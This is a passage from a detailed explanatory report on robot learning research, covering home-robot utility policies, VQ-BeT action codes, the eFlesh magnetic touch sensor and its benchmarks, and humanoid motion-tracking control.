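Etukuru, Naka and colleagues (2024) returned to demonstrations in *Robot Utility Models*, but collected them in advance, in enough places that the robot would need none from a new home. They trained a separate policy for each of five skills: opening cabinet doors, opening drawers, pulling a tissue from a box, picking up a paper bag, and standing a fallen bottle upright. Each policy learned from roughly 1,000 demonstrations in about 40 environments, except the one for opening drawers, which had only 525 demonstrations. A new version of the Stick needed no calibration, so the team could walk into a home goods shop, record for a few minutes and leave.

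They tested the policies on a Stretch in 25 settings that did not appear in the training data, five per skill, with ten trials in each. The team took the robot to unfamiliar kitchens for some settings and bought new furniture or found new objects for others, so these were not 25 different homes. The policies succeeded in 74.4% of trials without further training. Two of them also worked on another make of robot arm, though performance dropped by roughly 10%.

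The team then added the check that OK-Robot had lacked. After each attempt, the software sent every other camera frame to GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images, and asked it a yes-or-no question such as whether the drawer was open. If the answer was no, the robot returned to its starting position and tried again, up to ten times. This raised the success rate to 90%, and successful trials took 1.31 attempts on average.

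If every attempt were independent and the checker never made a mistake, a second attempt would raise the success rate to about 93% (1 − 0.256²), and ten attempts would leave almost no failures. The system fell short of this partly because GPT-4o accepted failed attempts as successes in 4.8% of trials, which accounts for about half of the remaining errors. It judged a closed bin door to be open because the door had a hole in it, and it often could not tell from the camera's angle whether the gripper was holding a bag. Retrying could not fix many of the other failures, such as when a bottle rolled off the table or the tissue box came up along with the tissue.

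Etukuru and colleagues also tested what made the data useful. They compared two training sets of equal size, one with about 25 demonstrations from each of many environments and the other with about 200 from each of five or six. For standing bottles upright, the policy trained on few environments lost 50% of its performance. For doors, both sets worked well, probably because cabinet doors look much alike. The result agrees with the 2018 grasping study. When a task varies from home to home, an extra demonstration in a familiar kitchen helps much less than one in a new kitchen. Data from people who had already used the Stick and seen its results on a robot was also more useful on every task than the same amount of data from beginners.

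The utility models were more limited than their name suggests. The robot had to start in front of the right cabinet, and its two fingers couldn't turn a round doorknob. It sometimes pulled a cloth drawer all the way out because the image didn't show the drawer starting to sag. The team suggested adding force sensors to the fingertips to address this, and Pinto's laboratory later made touch a separate research topic.

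### Why the policy used codes for movements

With a thousand demonstrations by many people, averaging becomes a real danger, as in the earlier case of the chair leg. Suppose that a bottle stands between the gripper and a cupboard handle. One demonstrator moves the gripper 10 cm to the left (−10) and another moves it 10 cm to the right (+10). Behaviour cloning with squared error looks for the action *a* that minimises

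½(*a* + 10)² + ½(*a* − 10)² = *a*² + 100

The minimum is at *a* = 0, so the policy sends the gripper straight ahead into the bottle. *Behavior Transformers* (2022), an earlier paper from Pinto's group, illustrates the same failure with a model that takes zero action because zero minimises its squared error.

The remedy is to make the policy choose between movements. Suppose code 1 stands for moves near −10 and code 2 for moves near +10. Training now teaches the policy to assign a probability to each code, which here would be one half. The policy cannot choose 0, because no code stands for it. The software draws a code at random, say code 1, and the gripper goes left. In the next image the gripper is already to the left of the bottle, where the only examples come from the person who went left, so the policy is likely to continue that way.

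Two codes would allow only two movements, which is far too imprecise for operating a door handle, so the policy also predicts a correction. If a bottle is a little wider than usual, the policy might choose code 1 and add −1.5 cm, for a movement of −11.5 cm.

The 2022 method found its codes with k-means, a standard procedure that sorts actions into *k* groups and represents each by its average. The designer has to pick *k*. If *k* is too small, moving left and moving right may end up in one group, and their average again leads into the bottle. If *k* is too large, a single way of moving is split into several codes. K-means also works poorly when an action consists of many related numbers.

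Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Behavior Generation with Latent Actions*, replaced k-means with learned codes. Their method is called VQ-BeT, for Vector-Quantized Behavior Transformer, and the utility models used it. It works much like the table of movement codes described earlier as one reading of ARI's "actionable tokens", but with two tables. After finding the entry in the first table closest to the encoded action *x*, the software subtracts it and looks up the remainder in the second:

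*x* ≈ *e*_i + *f*_j

The first entry, *e*_i, captures the rough movement and the second, *f*_j, captures the detail. A simplified example, without the encoder, starts with a move of −11.6 cm. If the first table holds −10 and +10, the nearest entry is −10, which leaves −1.6. If the second holds −2, 0 and +2, the nearest is −2. The two entries add up to −12, and a correction of +0.4 restores the original move. Using two tables also saves space, since 16 entries in each can represent 256 combinations.

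Training has two stages. The first fits the encoder, tables and decoder to the recorded actions. In the second, a transformer, the type of network behind language models, reads the recent observations and learns to predict both the codes and the correction. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

*L* = *L*_code + |*a* − (*â* + *c*)|

where *L*_code is high when the model gives a low probability to the demonstrator's codes, *a* is the demonstrator's action, *â* is the action decoded from the predicted codes, and *c* is the correction. The first code counts for more than the second in *L*_code, since an error there sends the gripper around the wrong side of the bottle. Performance dropped clearly when the team weighted the two equally or removed the second table.

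Lee and colleagues compared VQ-BeT on a Stretch robot with plain behaviour cloning and with Diffusion Policy, a popular method that starts from random movement and refines it in several passes. On short tasks such as closing a fridge, VQ-BeT succeeded in 47 of 50 trials, Diffusion Policy in 45 and plain cloning in 29. On sequences of two tasks, they succeeded in 19, 11 and 7 of 30 trials. On a task that involved closing both a fridge and a toaster oven, VQ-BeT closed them in either order, as the demonstrators had. VQ-BeT took 0.2 seconds to produce an action on the robot's own processor, while Diffusion Policy took 5.2. The utility models were trained on actions spaced 0.27 seconds apart, so VQ-BeT could run fast enough without an outside computer.

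The choice of method mattered less once there was more data. With around 1,000 demonstrations per skill, Etukuru and colleagues found that VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy performed about equally well. Plain behaviour cloning did nearly as well on the two skills where they tried it. There may be only one sensible way to pull open a drawer, so averaging the demonstrations would do little harm. VQ-BeT's codes should matter more in longer chores, where people do things in different orders.

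Lee and colleagues ended by suggesting that a shared set of codes might let researchers translate policies between different robots, "or even from human to robots". Pinto later described something similar, condensing human experience into actionable tokens. The similarity makes a learned vocabulary of movements a more likely reading of his phrase than his work on key points alone would suggest. But the suggestion was for future research, VQ-BeT did not translate policies between bodies, and there is no evidence that ARI built on its code.

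### Newer work and current results

The group later addressed several of these weaknesses. OK-Robot did not update its map after the initial scan, so it would look for a mug in its old place even if someone had moved it. *DynaMem* (2024) extends the same kind of map to homes where both objects and obstacles move. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (February 2026) returned to the utility models. According to its subtitle, their strength comes from "contact conditioning", which means giving the policy information about contact as an additional input. *YOR*, from the same month and apparently the same group, presents a new mobile robot with an arm. Better hardware was needed because the Stretch's limited reach and strength had caused failures in both Dobb-E and OK-Robot.

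Other teams have taken hand-held recording much further. *AIRoA-0* (2026), published in November, uses 16,151 hours of demonstrations that people made with a gripper in each hand, more than a thousand times the 13 hours behind Dobb-E. Its model trains only on these demonstrations, without teleoperation, simulation or reinforcement learning. To add a task, a person records it by hand, and the last stage of training takes less than four hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips. The project released the data and the model. But people made every demonstration, so none shows a robot making a mistake and recovering. The demonstrations therefore do little to teach the policy how to handle drifting into unfamiliar positions, a common problem in imitation learning.

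Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, provides a more direct measure of progress in unfamiliar homes. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the company reported that its robot completed 56% of whole tasks in 30 homes it had not seen before. Figure ran the evaluation itself, but it was strict, counting any run that needed a safety intervention as a failure. This result was probably harder to achieve than the utility models' older 90%, which is for single skills with the robot already facing the object. A task requiring five such skills in a row, each with a 90% success rate, would succeed only 59% of the time.

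Companies have also begun to sell humanoids for the home before they can do the housework alone. 1X offers its NEO robot with remote supervision by a company expert for chores it can't yet manage. According to an assessment in MIT Technology Review, which *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites, NEO still needed a remote operator for most tasks.

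## How does the eFlesh touch sensor work, and was it ARI's?

eFlesh is a soft, 3D-printed touch sensor that came from New York University, not from ARI. Some web pages credit "e-Flesh" to the company, probably because Pinto had a part in both. Pattabiraman, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *eFlesh*, introduced the design in June 2025, about a month after ARI's founding. All six authors, including Pinto, give NYU as their only affiliation. They list grants from Honda, Microsoft, Hyundai and two US government agencies, declare no competing interests and do not mention ARI.

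The team published the design files and code, so ARI or its competitors could have printed the sensor without a special arrangement. No known source shows that ARI did. The press quoted nothing about touch from the founders' posts on the sale or from Meta's statements. Still, Pinto argued in February 2026 that robots should feel what they touch, so it would be surprising if his company had ignored touch sensing.

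There is more evidence of a link through people. Erciyes, whose unnamed startup was probably ARI, co-wrote the paper on AnySkin, the sensor that preceded eFlesh, and Venkatesh Pattabiraman and colleagues thank him for feedback on eFlesh. Pattabiraman, who built the eFlesh prototypes and ran the experiments, may also have helped to build ARI, but he has not publicly confirmed it. Neither connection establishes that ARI used the sensor.

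### From a push to fifteen numbers

A magnetic touch sensor measures force indirectly. When an object presses on the sensor's soft material, a magnet inside the material moves, and a chip underneath measures the change in the magnetic field. In eFlesh, the soft material is a lattice of thin beams made of TPU, a rubbery plastic. The standard block is 40 mm square and 24 mm high, with three layers of 25 cells, each an 8 mm cube.

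A hobbyist 3D printer builds the block and pauses just before it closes four small pouches in the middle layer. A person presses a neodymium magnet into each pouch and resumes the print, which seals the magnets in. The person then slides a circuit board with five magnetometers, chips that measure magnetic fields, into a slot in the base. The manual work takes less than five minutes, and the magnets cost under $5.

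The sensor works because a magnet's field weakens quickly with distance. *Hall Effect-Based Tactile Force Detection Sensor for Robot-Assisted Minimally Invasive Surgery* (2026), which describes a much smaller magnetic sensor, gives the usual rule that the field falls with the cube of the distance:

*B* ≈ *k*/*d*³

Here *B* is the strength of the field, *d* is the distance from the magnet and *k* depends on the magnet. If a push moves a magnet from 12 mm above a chip to 11 mm, the field at the chip rises by about 30%, since (12/11)³ is 1.30. At 24 mm, where the field is an eighth as strong as at 12 mm, the same movement would raise it by only 14%. The rule is only approximate this close to a magnet 9.5 mm wide, but it explains why a thicker cushion makes the signal harder to read.

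A force along the surface, called shear, moves the magnets sideways, which changes both the direction and the strength of the field at each magnetometer. A robot's fingers are subject to shear when they grip a cup by its sides and the cup's weight pulls down on them. Each magnetometer measures the field in three directions, so the five of them produce 15 numbers, 100 times a second.

No simple formula converts those numbers back into a force, because the lattice bends unevenly and every magnet affects every chip. The team therefore trained small neural networks on examples. The network for contact position takes the 15 changes in the field and outputs the position across the surface in two directions and the depth of the dent. It has two hidden layers of 128 units, or about 19,000 adjustable numbers, and trains in less than five minutes on one graphics card. Separate networks estimate force.

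### Choosing the stiffness

The lattice lets a designer make the sensor softer or harder without changing the plastic. The usual measure of stiffness is Young's modulus, *E*, which is the pressure on a material divided by the fraction of its height that it loses:

*E* = (*F*/*A*) / (Δ*h*/*h*)

*F* is the force, *A* the area it acts on, *h* the original height and Δ*h* the loss of height. A lattice has a far lower *E* than the solid plastic because its thin beams bend under the force. Larger cells make the lattice softer if the beam thickness stays the same, and thicker beams make it stiffer if the cell size stays the same. A softer sensor responds to lighter touches but reaches the end of its range sooner.

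In the standard block, the bottom layer is 0.1% as stiff as the solid plastic, the middle layer 0.15% and the top layer 0.2%. All three layers carry the same force, so the bottom one compresses twice as much as the top one. If the layers behaved like ideal springs, pressing the surface down by 1 mm would lower the magnets by about 0.62 mm, compared with 0.5 mm in a uniform block. The magnet pouches stiffen a real block, so these figures are only a rough guide, but Pattabiraman and colleagues did measure a stronger signal from the graded design.

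They also estimated the lightest detectable force, defined as the force that produces a signal six times the size of the random noise. The estimates were 0.04 newtons (N), about the weight of four grams, for a graded block, 0.23 N for a uniform block at least five times as stiff, and 0.64 N for AnySkin.

### Keeping other magnets out

Any magnetic sensor also responds to magnets unrelated to touch. The team moved an iPhone, an AirPods case, pliers, scissors and other household objects around eFlesh, and the strongest disturbance was equivalent to less than 1 mm of compression. That is a good result for a magnetic sensor, but the error is not trivial, because the deepest dents in the localisation test were only 4.2 mm.

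The worst interference came from a second eFlesh. With all the magnets facing the same way, a neighbouring sensor could produce a false signal as large as the one from half the maximum compression, which would make the design useless on a hand with several fingers. The team therefore turned every other magnet upside down. A sensor some distance away is almost equally far from the upward-facing and downward-facing magnets, so their fields nearly cancel there. The block's own chips sit much closer to some magnets than to others, so they still get a strong signal.

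Because of this cancellation, the combined field of four magnets in a chequerboard falls with roughly the fifth power of distance, while a single magnet's field falls with the cube. Doubling the distance cuts the combined field to about 1/32, instead of 1/8. Pattabiraman and colleagues report that alternating the magnets reduced the stray field a hundredfold, and that interference between two sensors was then equivalent to a force of less than 0.2 N. In AnySkin, by contrast, the largest interference from a neighbour was more than 20 times the largest signal from touch.

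Even so, 0.2 N is five times the lightest force that the graded block can detect. A robot with eFlesh on two neighbouring fingers might confuse a very light touch on one finger with the movement of the other. The assembly instructions also have all the north poles facing up, so it isn't clear that the sensors in the paper's other tests had the alternating layout.

### ReSkin, AnySkin and cameras

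eFlesh descends from a sensor that Meta helped to create. Meta AI's *ReSkin* announced a magnetic skin developed with Carnegie Mellon University, and Aupperlee (2021), in *ReSkin Could Help Researchers Discover a Sense of Touch*, described it as being as easy to apply as a bandage. Its first author, Raunaq Bhirangi, later moved to NYU, where he worked with Pinto on AnySkin and then on eFlesh. Bhirangi writes on his home page that AnySkin builds on ReSkin. So when Meta bought ARI in 2026, it was hiring a founder whose group had been developing a Meta idea for some time.

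ReSkin and AnySkin use a rubbery sheet full of magnetic particles rather than separate magnets. The sheet lies over the magnetometers, and the user can peel it off and replace it when it wears out. However, two sheets rarely have quite the same magnetism. ReSkin used a learning algorithm to recalibrate itself after the sheet was replaced. AnySkin relied on making the sheets more consistent, but that required a pulse magnetiser, a specialised machine that few laboratories own. eFlesh avoids both the variation between sheets and the need for a pulse magnetiser by using factory-made magnets of a standard strength.

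The signals from three separately made eFlesh sensors differed by less than 5% over the range of forces when the team pressed on them. The largest difference was equivalent to just under 1 N. This consistency means that a company that wears out a sensor every few weeks doesn't have to record its training data again. An error of nearly 1 N is acceptable when a robot pushes in a plug, but it could be enough to crush a raspberry.

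*Neuro Inspired Robotics*, a November 2026 survey, is less positive about magnetic skins. It lists three problems: drift as the material ages, the need to recalibrate for each new skin, and hysteresis, where the reading for a given force depends on whether the force is rising or falling. The survey describes magnetised rubber, so the recalibration problem applies more to ReSkin than to eFlesh. But eFlesh's plastic beams also bend thousands of times, and Pattabiraman and colleagues did not publish a test of wear over weeks or months.

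The main alternative is a small camera inside the fingertip. *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (2025) explains that the camera photographs a lit, flexible membrane from behind, and software works out the forces from how the membrane deforms. Meta also developed a sensor of this kind, DIGIT, and released its design in 2020. Meta AI's *Teaching robots to perceive, understand, and interact through touch* says DIGIT had hundreds of thousands more contact points than commercial sensors of the time.

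A camera-based touch sensor can show details that 15 magnetic readings cannot, such as the edge of a coin or the weave of a cloth. But a camera needs some distance to focus, which makes the fingertip bulky and rigid and rules out many shapes. Data also transfers poorly between designs, because each has its own lighting, shape and markings on the gel. Meta AI released Sparsh, a general-purpose model for reading camera-based touch sensors, partly to overcome this problem. According to the survey, no single type of sensor combines fine detail, very high speed and a measurement of shear.

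### What the bench tests measured

A robot arm tested how well eFlesh locates a contact by pressing a round tip 6 mm wide into the block at a grid of 900 points spaced 1 mm apart, to depths between 0.2 and 4.2 mm. It covered the grid five times. The network trained on the first four passes and predicted the positions in the fifth. Its root-mean-square error, a measure that gives large mistakes extra weight, was 0.5 mm across the surface and 0.16 mm in depth.

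Testing on the last pass was a fair choice because soft sensors drift. When the team mixed all five passes and tested on a random sample, the error was only 0.4 mm, so drift within a single experiment had raised it by about a quarter. But the test covered only one kind of contact. The training data came from a single round tip and included no examples of a long edge or of two objects touching the block at once.

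For force straight into the surface, called normal force, the arm pressed a flat plate onto the block with up to 30 N while a weighing scale underneath recorded the true value. The network trained on the first 7,200 readings and predicted the next 1,800 with an error of 0.27 N, and it was never wrong by as much as 1 N. (Pattabiraman and colleagues convert the 0.27 N into a pressure of 125 pascals, but spread over the whole face of the block it comes to about 169.)

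In the shear test, a gripper with eFlesh on both fingertips held a foam cleaning stick and pressed the end against the scale, so that the stick pushed along the surface of the sensors with up to 17.5 N. The foam's grip allowed large forces without slipping. The error was 0.12 N, less than half the error for normal force, though over a smaller range of forces.

To detect slip, the team attached eFlesh to a Stretch, the one-armed robot that Dobb-E and OK-Robot also used. A person tugged on an object in the gripper for one or two seconds, and someone else watched the video and labelled each moment "force" or "no-force". The training data had four recordings for each of 30 everyday objects. The software took a short window of readings, calculated the strength of the sideways field at each chip, the largest change, and how much the signal varied, and fed these to a linear classifier. The classifier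 was right 95% of the time on 20 new objects.

The result is useful because such a simple method worked on unfamiliar objects. But the labels recorded whether someone was pulling on the object, not whether it had moved in the gripper. If a person tugged at a firmly held mug, that would count as "force" even if the mug didn't slip. The classifier is therefore closer to detecting pulls, which a robot would need to do when handing someone a cup, than to detecting that the cup is about to fall.

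### Four tasks that need precision

For a robot company, the most important tests are those in which touch changed what the robot did. In these, Pattabiraman and colleagues used a single arm with a two-fingered gripper and an eFlesh block on each fingertip. People demonstrated four tasks by teleoperating the arm with a Meta Quest 3 headset, which does not address the separate problem of recording force directly from human hands.

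The policy followed an earlier NYU design called Visuo-Skin. One encoder handles the images from four cameras, and a smaller one handles the 15 readings from each fingertip. A transformer combines the results and outputs a short sequence of movements. The policy receives the raw magnetic readings, not an estimate in newtons, so it doesn't need calibration against a scale. This partly answers an objection in *ShapeForce* (2025), a paper on a soft robot wrist, that most low-cost touch sensors require calibration or special electronics. eFlesh still needs its magnetometer board, of course. (*ShapeForce* also lists ReSkin and AnySkin among camera-based sensors, which is a mistake.)

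For each task, the team compared a policy that used vision and touch with one that used vision alone, over 30 trials each:

| Task | Demonstrations | Successes, vision only | Successes, vision and touch | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a USB cable | 36 | 10 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 50 |
| Inserting a power plug | 48 | 14 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 47 |
| Erasing a whiteboard | 24 | 17 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 40 |
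| Swiping a credit card | 32 | 19 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 27 |
| All four | 140 | 60 of 120 (50%) | 109 of 120 (91%) | 41 |

The paper gives the improvement as 40% in one place and 41% in another, meaning percentage points in both cases. The success rate rose from 50% to 91%, a relative increase of 82%. It is probably more useful to look at the failure rate, which fell from 50% to 9%.

The robot's behaviour changed in ways that make the numbers believable. With vision alone, it pushed the USB cable down at the first point of contact, whether or not it had found the socket. With touch, it moved the connector around until the forces indicated that it was lined up before pushing. On the whiteboard, the vision-only policy often started wiping before the eraser reached the surface, or kept pressing after it had. Even with touch, the plug sometimes failed because its prongs met the hole for the earth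 pin, which apparently felt similar to the right place.

Thirty trials are enough to show that touch helped. Card swiping had the smallest gain, and if touch had made no difference to it, a gap this large would still appear in about 3% of such experiments. For each of the other three tasks, the figure is below 0.1%. These calculations treat the trials as independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the same robot repeated the same task.

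These trials are not enough to establish how reliable the robot is. By a standard 95% interval, 27 successes out of 30 are consistent with a true success rate of 74% to 97%. The single failure on the whiteboard task is consistent with a true failure rate from under 1% to about 17%, a range wide enough to matter in a home. All 30 trials of a task also used one setup, with the same card reader or power strip. The team varied how the robot held the object but did not try other sockets, rooms or lighting. In earlier work in homes, Pinto had found that success in one place was a poor guide to success in another.

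### A comparison from outside NYU

*TacO* (Zorin, Si and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an outside test of eFlesh. It compared six touch sensors on robot arms at two institutions. It isn't fully independent, because ARI's co-founder Wang is an author, the team thanks Pattabiraman for discussions and sensor samples, and the first author, Anya Zorin, had given feedback on the eFlesh paper. But the researchers tested eFlesh and its competitors in the same way, and they reported results unfavorable to eFlesh.

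In their plug test, the camera could not see the prongs during insertion. With eFlesh, success rose from 3 in 10 trials to 7 in 10. NYU also found an improvement, but its success rate with eFlesh was much higher, at 28 in 30. With ten trials per policy, a gap this large would appear about 18% of the time even if touch made no difference. A $27 contact microphone, which records vibrations rather than force, also succeeded in 7 of 10 trials.

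In a second task, the robot had to turn a container on a table without lifting it or letting it slide. eFlesh raised success from 5 in 10 to 8 in 10. The robot succeeded 7 times in 10 with a commercial camera-based sensor called Daimon, and 8 times with a pressure pad that outputs a single number. In this comparison, eFlesh costs about $35, Daimon $965 and the pressure pad $5. When the team gave the policy only eFlesh's shear readings, it succeeded 9 times in 10, compared with 7 for the normal-force readings alone. This suggests sideways force was the more useful signal here, although a difference of two trials is weak evidence.

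The results were less clear when the robot had to pick up a can that was either empty or full of marbles. With eFlesh, touch raised success on the full can from 8 in 10 to 10 in 10 but lowered it on the empty can from 9 in 10 to 8 in 10. Across the sensors, policies without touch tended to close the gripper to an average width for both cans. This is the averaging problem of behaviour cloning again, since the image did not show which can was full.

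Zorin and colleagues also found that a sensor's material affects how well a robot performs even when its policy ignores the touch readings. Among such policies, those using soft, high-friction fingertips such as eFlesh picked up and placed the can 81% of the time, against 62.5% for those using slippery ones. Slippery fingertips did better in the turning task, since a sticky fingertip tends to lift the container. A team that adds eFlesh to a bare metal gripper and sees an improvement should therefore check how much of it comes from better grip.

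The benchmark confirmed that eFlesh's readings drift. A motor pressed each sensor with a constant force for 30 seconds, released it for 30 seconds and repeated the cycle for an hour. eFlesh's readings moved steadily over that hour, which the team thought a different lattice might fix. Drift did not determine which sensors worked best, however. Daimon was among the most repeatable, but on the can it still did slightly worse with touch than without it.

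### Fitting it to a hand

Pattabiraman and colleagues warn that stronger magnetic fields, such as those around power equipment or servers, could still disrupt the sensor, and they suggest magnetic shielding as future work. A home has fewer such places than a factory, but a humanoid has electric motors in its arms and sometimes its fingers. The paper's interference tests covered household objects and other sensors, but not a motor running beside the magnetometers.

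The team's software also limits the sensor's shape. It takes a 3D model of a part, fills its bounding box with cells and cuts away everything outside the part's convex hull, the shape that tightly stretched cling film would form around it. This works for a rounded fingertip or the foot of a four-legged robot, but it would fill in the hollow of a cupped palm, so a designer would have to build the palm from several convex pieces.

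Size may be the hardest problem for dexterous hands. The 40 mm block in the main tests is about twice as wide as a person's fingertip. The published tool also supports magnets half as wide, but a smaller magnet has a weaker field and has to sit closer to the chip. The surgical sensor is 6.5 mm across its narrowest side and has a gap of 0.7 mm between magnet and chip, which leaves little soft material to compress. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* notes that most robot hands with touch have it only on the pads of the fingertips. The palm and the sides of the fingers, which people use to steer scissors or chopsticks, usually have none.

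## How does a humanoid learn to control its whole body?

A humanoid usually learns to control its whole body through reinforcement learning in a simulator, with a reward for copying a recorded person's movements while staying upright. Researchers call this motion tracking. Meta said it expected ARI's team to bring expertise in whole-body humanoid control. The main public evidence of that expertise is five papers that Wang co-wrote between February 2024 and June 2025, four of them with Cheng. Pinto co-wrote none of them, and none describes a controller built at ARI.

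### Why reaching threatens balance

A robot standing still stays up only if its centre of mass is above the area its feet cover. The H1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, weighs about 51.5 kg. Suppose one of its arms weighs 4 kg and reaches out, moving the arm's centre of mass 30 cm forward. The whole robot's centre of mass then moves forward by 4 × 30/51.5, or 2.3 cm. Lifting a 2 kg pan 60 cm in front of the body adds about as much again. If the robot also bends, moving 25 kg of torso forward by 20 cm, that adds nearly 10 cm, and the total could put the centre of mass beyond the toes unless the hips also move back.

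Speed makes balance harder, since an arm that swings forward quickly pushes the torso back. Small errors near the ground matter too. If the body's centre is 90 cm up, a 2° error at the ankle moves it by about 3 cm. A bad arm movement could make a humanoid fall, whereas the Stretch, whose wheeled base holds it up, would usually just miss the cup.

*EMP* (2025), a paper on imitating arm movements while standing, gives some idea of how hard whole-body control is. In simulation, a policy that controlled the whole body at once succeeded 64.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for one that treated the upper and lower body separately. Changing difficult arm movements into ones the robot could manage raised the success rate to 97.8%.

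Researchers had worked on the same problem with four-legged robots, which are harder to knock over. Cheng, Pathak and Zipeng Fu trained a single policy to control both the robot's legs and an arm mounted on its back. Wang's laboratory worked on visual whole-body control, in which one policy uses camera images to set a target position for the gripper and another moves the legs and arm to reach it. The humanoid papers mostly concern the second policy's task, carrying out a movement that has already been specified.

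### From a recording to a working policy

The recordings come from motion capture, in which cameras or body-worn sensors measure how a person's joints move. Computer graphics researchers had already collected many hours of this data. But a robot can't copy it directly, because a standard digital human in graphics has 69 degrees of freedom and the H1 has 19. So the first step is to adapt the motions to the robot's body, which is called retargeting.

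*Expressive Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots* (Cheng, Ji et al., 2024) copied the rotation of each of a person's joints onto the H1 robot. The H1 has three motors at each shoulder and hip, with axes at right angles. The software describes the person's rotation as an angle θ around an axis *a*, and sets the three motor angles to θ*a*. For example, a 60° turn around the axis (0.8, 0.6, 0) becomes 48°, 36° and 0°. The elbow has only one motor, so the software keeps the bend and loses any twist of the forearm. *HOVER* (He, Xiao et al., 2024) used a more careful method, which changed the digital human's proportions to fit the robot and then searched for robot poses that put key points of the body in matching places.

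Next, a policy practises the retargeted motion in a simulator. At each step it receives the pose from the recording and the robot's current state, and outputs a target angle for each joint. A motor controller turns each target into a torque:

torque = *k*_p × (target angle − actual angle) − *k*_d × joint speed

A higher *k*_p makes the joint stiffer. Cheng and colleagues found that simulated characters in graphics often use values about ten times higher than real motors can deliver, so the characters' controllers don't work on a robot without changes.

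The reward depends on the error *e*, the difference between the robot's movement and the recorded one. A typical form is

*r* = exp(−*k* × *e*²)

*GMT* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used this form for joint angles, with *k* = 1. If each of the robot's 23 joints is off by 0.1 radians (about 6°), the squared errors add up to 0.23 and the reward is exp(−0.23), or 0.79. If each is off by 0.2 radians, the reward falls to 0.40. The reward is 1 for a perfect match and slightly above 0 for a very poor one.

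Cheng and colleagues used the absolute error instead of the squared error. Their reward for speed was 6 × exp(−4|*e*|), so an error of 0.1 metres per second reduces it from 6 to about 4. With the squared error, it would still be almost 5.8. The absolute error therefore gives the policy a stronger incentive to correct small errors.

Both teams penalized things like jerky movements. In one of Cheng's tests, each attempt began in a default pose, and the policy learned to fall immediately because that ended the penalties. The team avoided this by starting each attempt from a random moment in a recording.

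Training takes a lot of practice but not necessarily much hardware. Chen and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated robots in parallel and collected about 6.8 billion samples. If each sample is one command and the robot receives 50 a second, the samples amount to more than four years of continuous movement. The training took about three days on one consumer graphics card.

For sim-to-real transfer, Chen and colleagues varied friction between 0.1 and 2.0, body mass by up to 3 kg either way, and motor strength by up to 20%. They pushed the robot to speeds of up to 1 metre per second and delayed its commands by up to 20 milliseconds. They also modelled the gears, which multiply a motor's inertia at the joint by the square of the gear ratio. If the motor turns 20 times for each turn of the joint, its inertia there is multiplied by 400. The range of delays may still have been too narrow. In *ExBody2*,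 Ji, Peng and colleagues (2024) report command delays of 18 to 30 milliseconds on the same model of robot, although GMT's own delay may have been shorter.

### The teacher and the student

A simulator can provide information that a real robot can't measure directly, such as how fast its body is moving and how slippery the floor is. Learning is much easier with this information, so researchers often train two policies, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives the simulator's full state and learns by reinforcement learning. The student receives only what the robot's sensors can provide, plus a short history, and learns to reproduce the teacher's actions, a process called distillation.

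GMT's student receives the last 20 sets of readings, which cover 0.4 seconds of movement. This history contains clues about the robot's surroundings. For example, if the robot pushes off and its body turns less than expected, the floor may be slippery.

The student controls the simulated robot during this stage, and the teacher computes the right action for every position the robot reaches. Training then reduces the squared difference between the student's action and the teacher's. Plain behaviour cloning lacks these corrections for the policy's own mistakes. A simulated teacher can supply them 50 times a second, faster than a human demonstrator could.

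GMT lost little accuracy at this stage. On one test set, the average position error of key body parts was 42 mm for both teacher and student. The student's speed error was 11% higher, as one might expect for a policy that has to infer its speed.

### ExBody: the arms imitate and the legs follow

Cheng and colleagues' system, ExBody, avoided some of the difficulty by imitating only the upper body. Its reward measured how closely nine of the H1's joints, and the positions of its shoulders, elbows and hands, matched the recording. The legs had to produce the right speed, heading and tilt, but did not have to copy the person's steps. An operator could therefore steer the robot with a joystick while its arms replayed a wave or a boxing routine.

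The training set had 780 clips from Carnegie Mellon's motion-capture collection, 3.7 hours in total, of which about two-thirds was walking. The team left out recordings that involved heavy objects, rough ground or physical contact with other people.

In simulation, a version that also had to imitate the legs did worse on every measure. It fell sooner, and its reward for matching the commanded speed was 23% lower. Where the person in the recording took a single step, the robot often took several to steady itself. This agrees with the results in *EMP* and suggests that copying human legs too closely can interfere with balance when the robot's weight and motors are different.

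On the physical H1, the team measured how far the body tilted during 10-second tests of 14 motions. ExBody tilted 0.051 radians (2.9°) on average, against 0.087 (5.0°) for a version with an extra reward for movements that a second network couldn't distinguish from the recordings. ExBody was therefore steadier, but these figures don't measure how accurately its arms followed the recordings. The robot also walked on gravel and grass and danced with a person, but Cheng and colleagues gave no success rate for either.

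### ExBody2: choosing what to imitate

In ExBody2, Ji and colleagues had the robot imitate leg movements again, this time using Unitree's G1, which is 1.32 metres tall. They also changed how the robot measured its errors. Some earlier systems tracked the position of each body part in the room. If the robot fell 30 cm behind a dancer, its hands and feet were 30 cm from their targets, and it might lunge to catch up. ExBody2 measures positions relative to the robot's own body and uses a separate speed target to move it through the room. The robot may end up in a slightly different place, but it can continue the dance.

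The other change was to the data. Carnegie Mellon's 1,919 recordings include somersaults and push-ups, which the G1 can't perform. The team first trained a policy on all of them and gave each recording a score based on errors in the lower body:

score = 0.1 × position error + 0.9 × joint-angle error

They removed recordings above a chosen limit and continued training on the rest. A limit of 0.15 worked best. A stricter limit left mostly simple movements, so the policy generalised poorly, while a looser one left in too many impossible movements. Selecting recordings also helped in a smaller experiment, where a policy trained on 250 hand-picked recordings had an average joint error of 0.115 radians across the full collection, compared with 0.129 for a policy trained on everything.

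On the real G1, ExBody2's average joint error was 0.107 radians (6.2°), compared with 0.140 for the team's version of OmniH2O, a rival system, and 0.218 for the original ExBody. But most of ExBody's error came from its legs, which it wasn't designed to match to the recording. For the upper body alone, ExBody2's error was 0.109 radians, 11% lower than ExBody's 0.122. The measurements came from the robot's own motors during a selected set of motions, so they don't show whether its hands reached the right places in the room.

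ExBody2 was most accurate after further training on one type of movement, such as dancing. But this produced a separate policy for each type, and the team had no smooth way to switch between them. A robot would need to switch smoothly to walk to a sink, crouch and reach under it.

### AMO: bending further than the recordings

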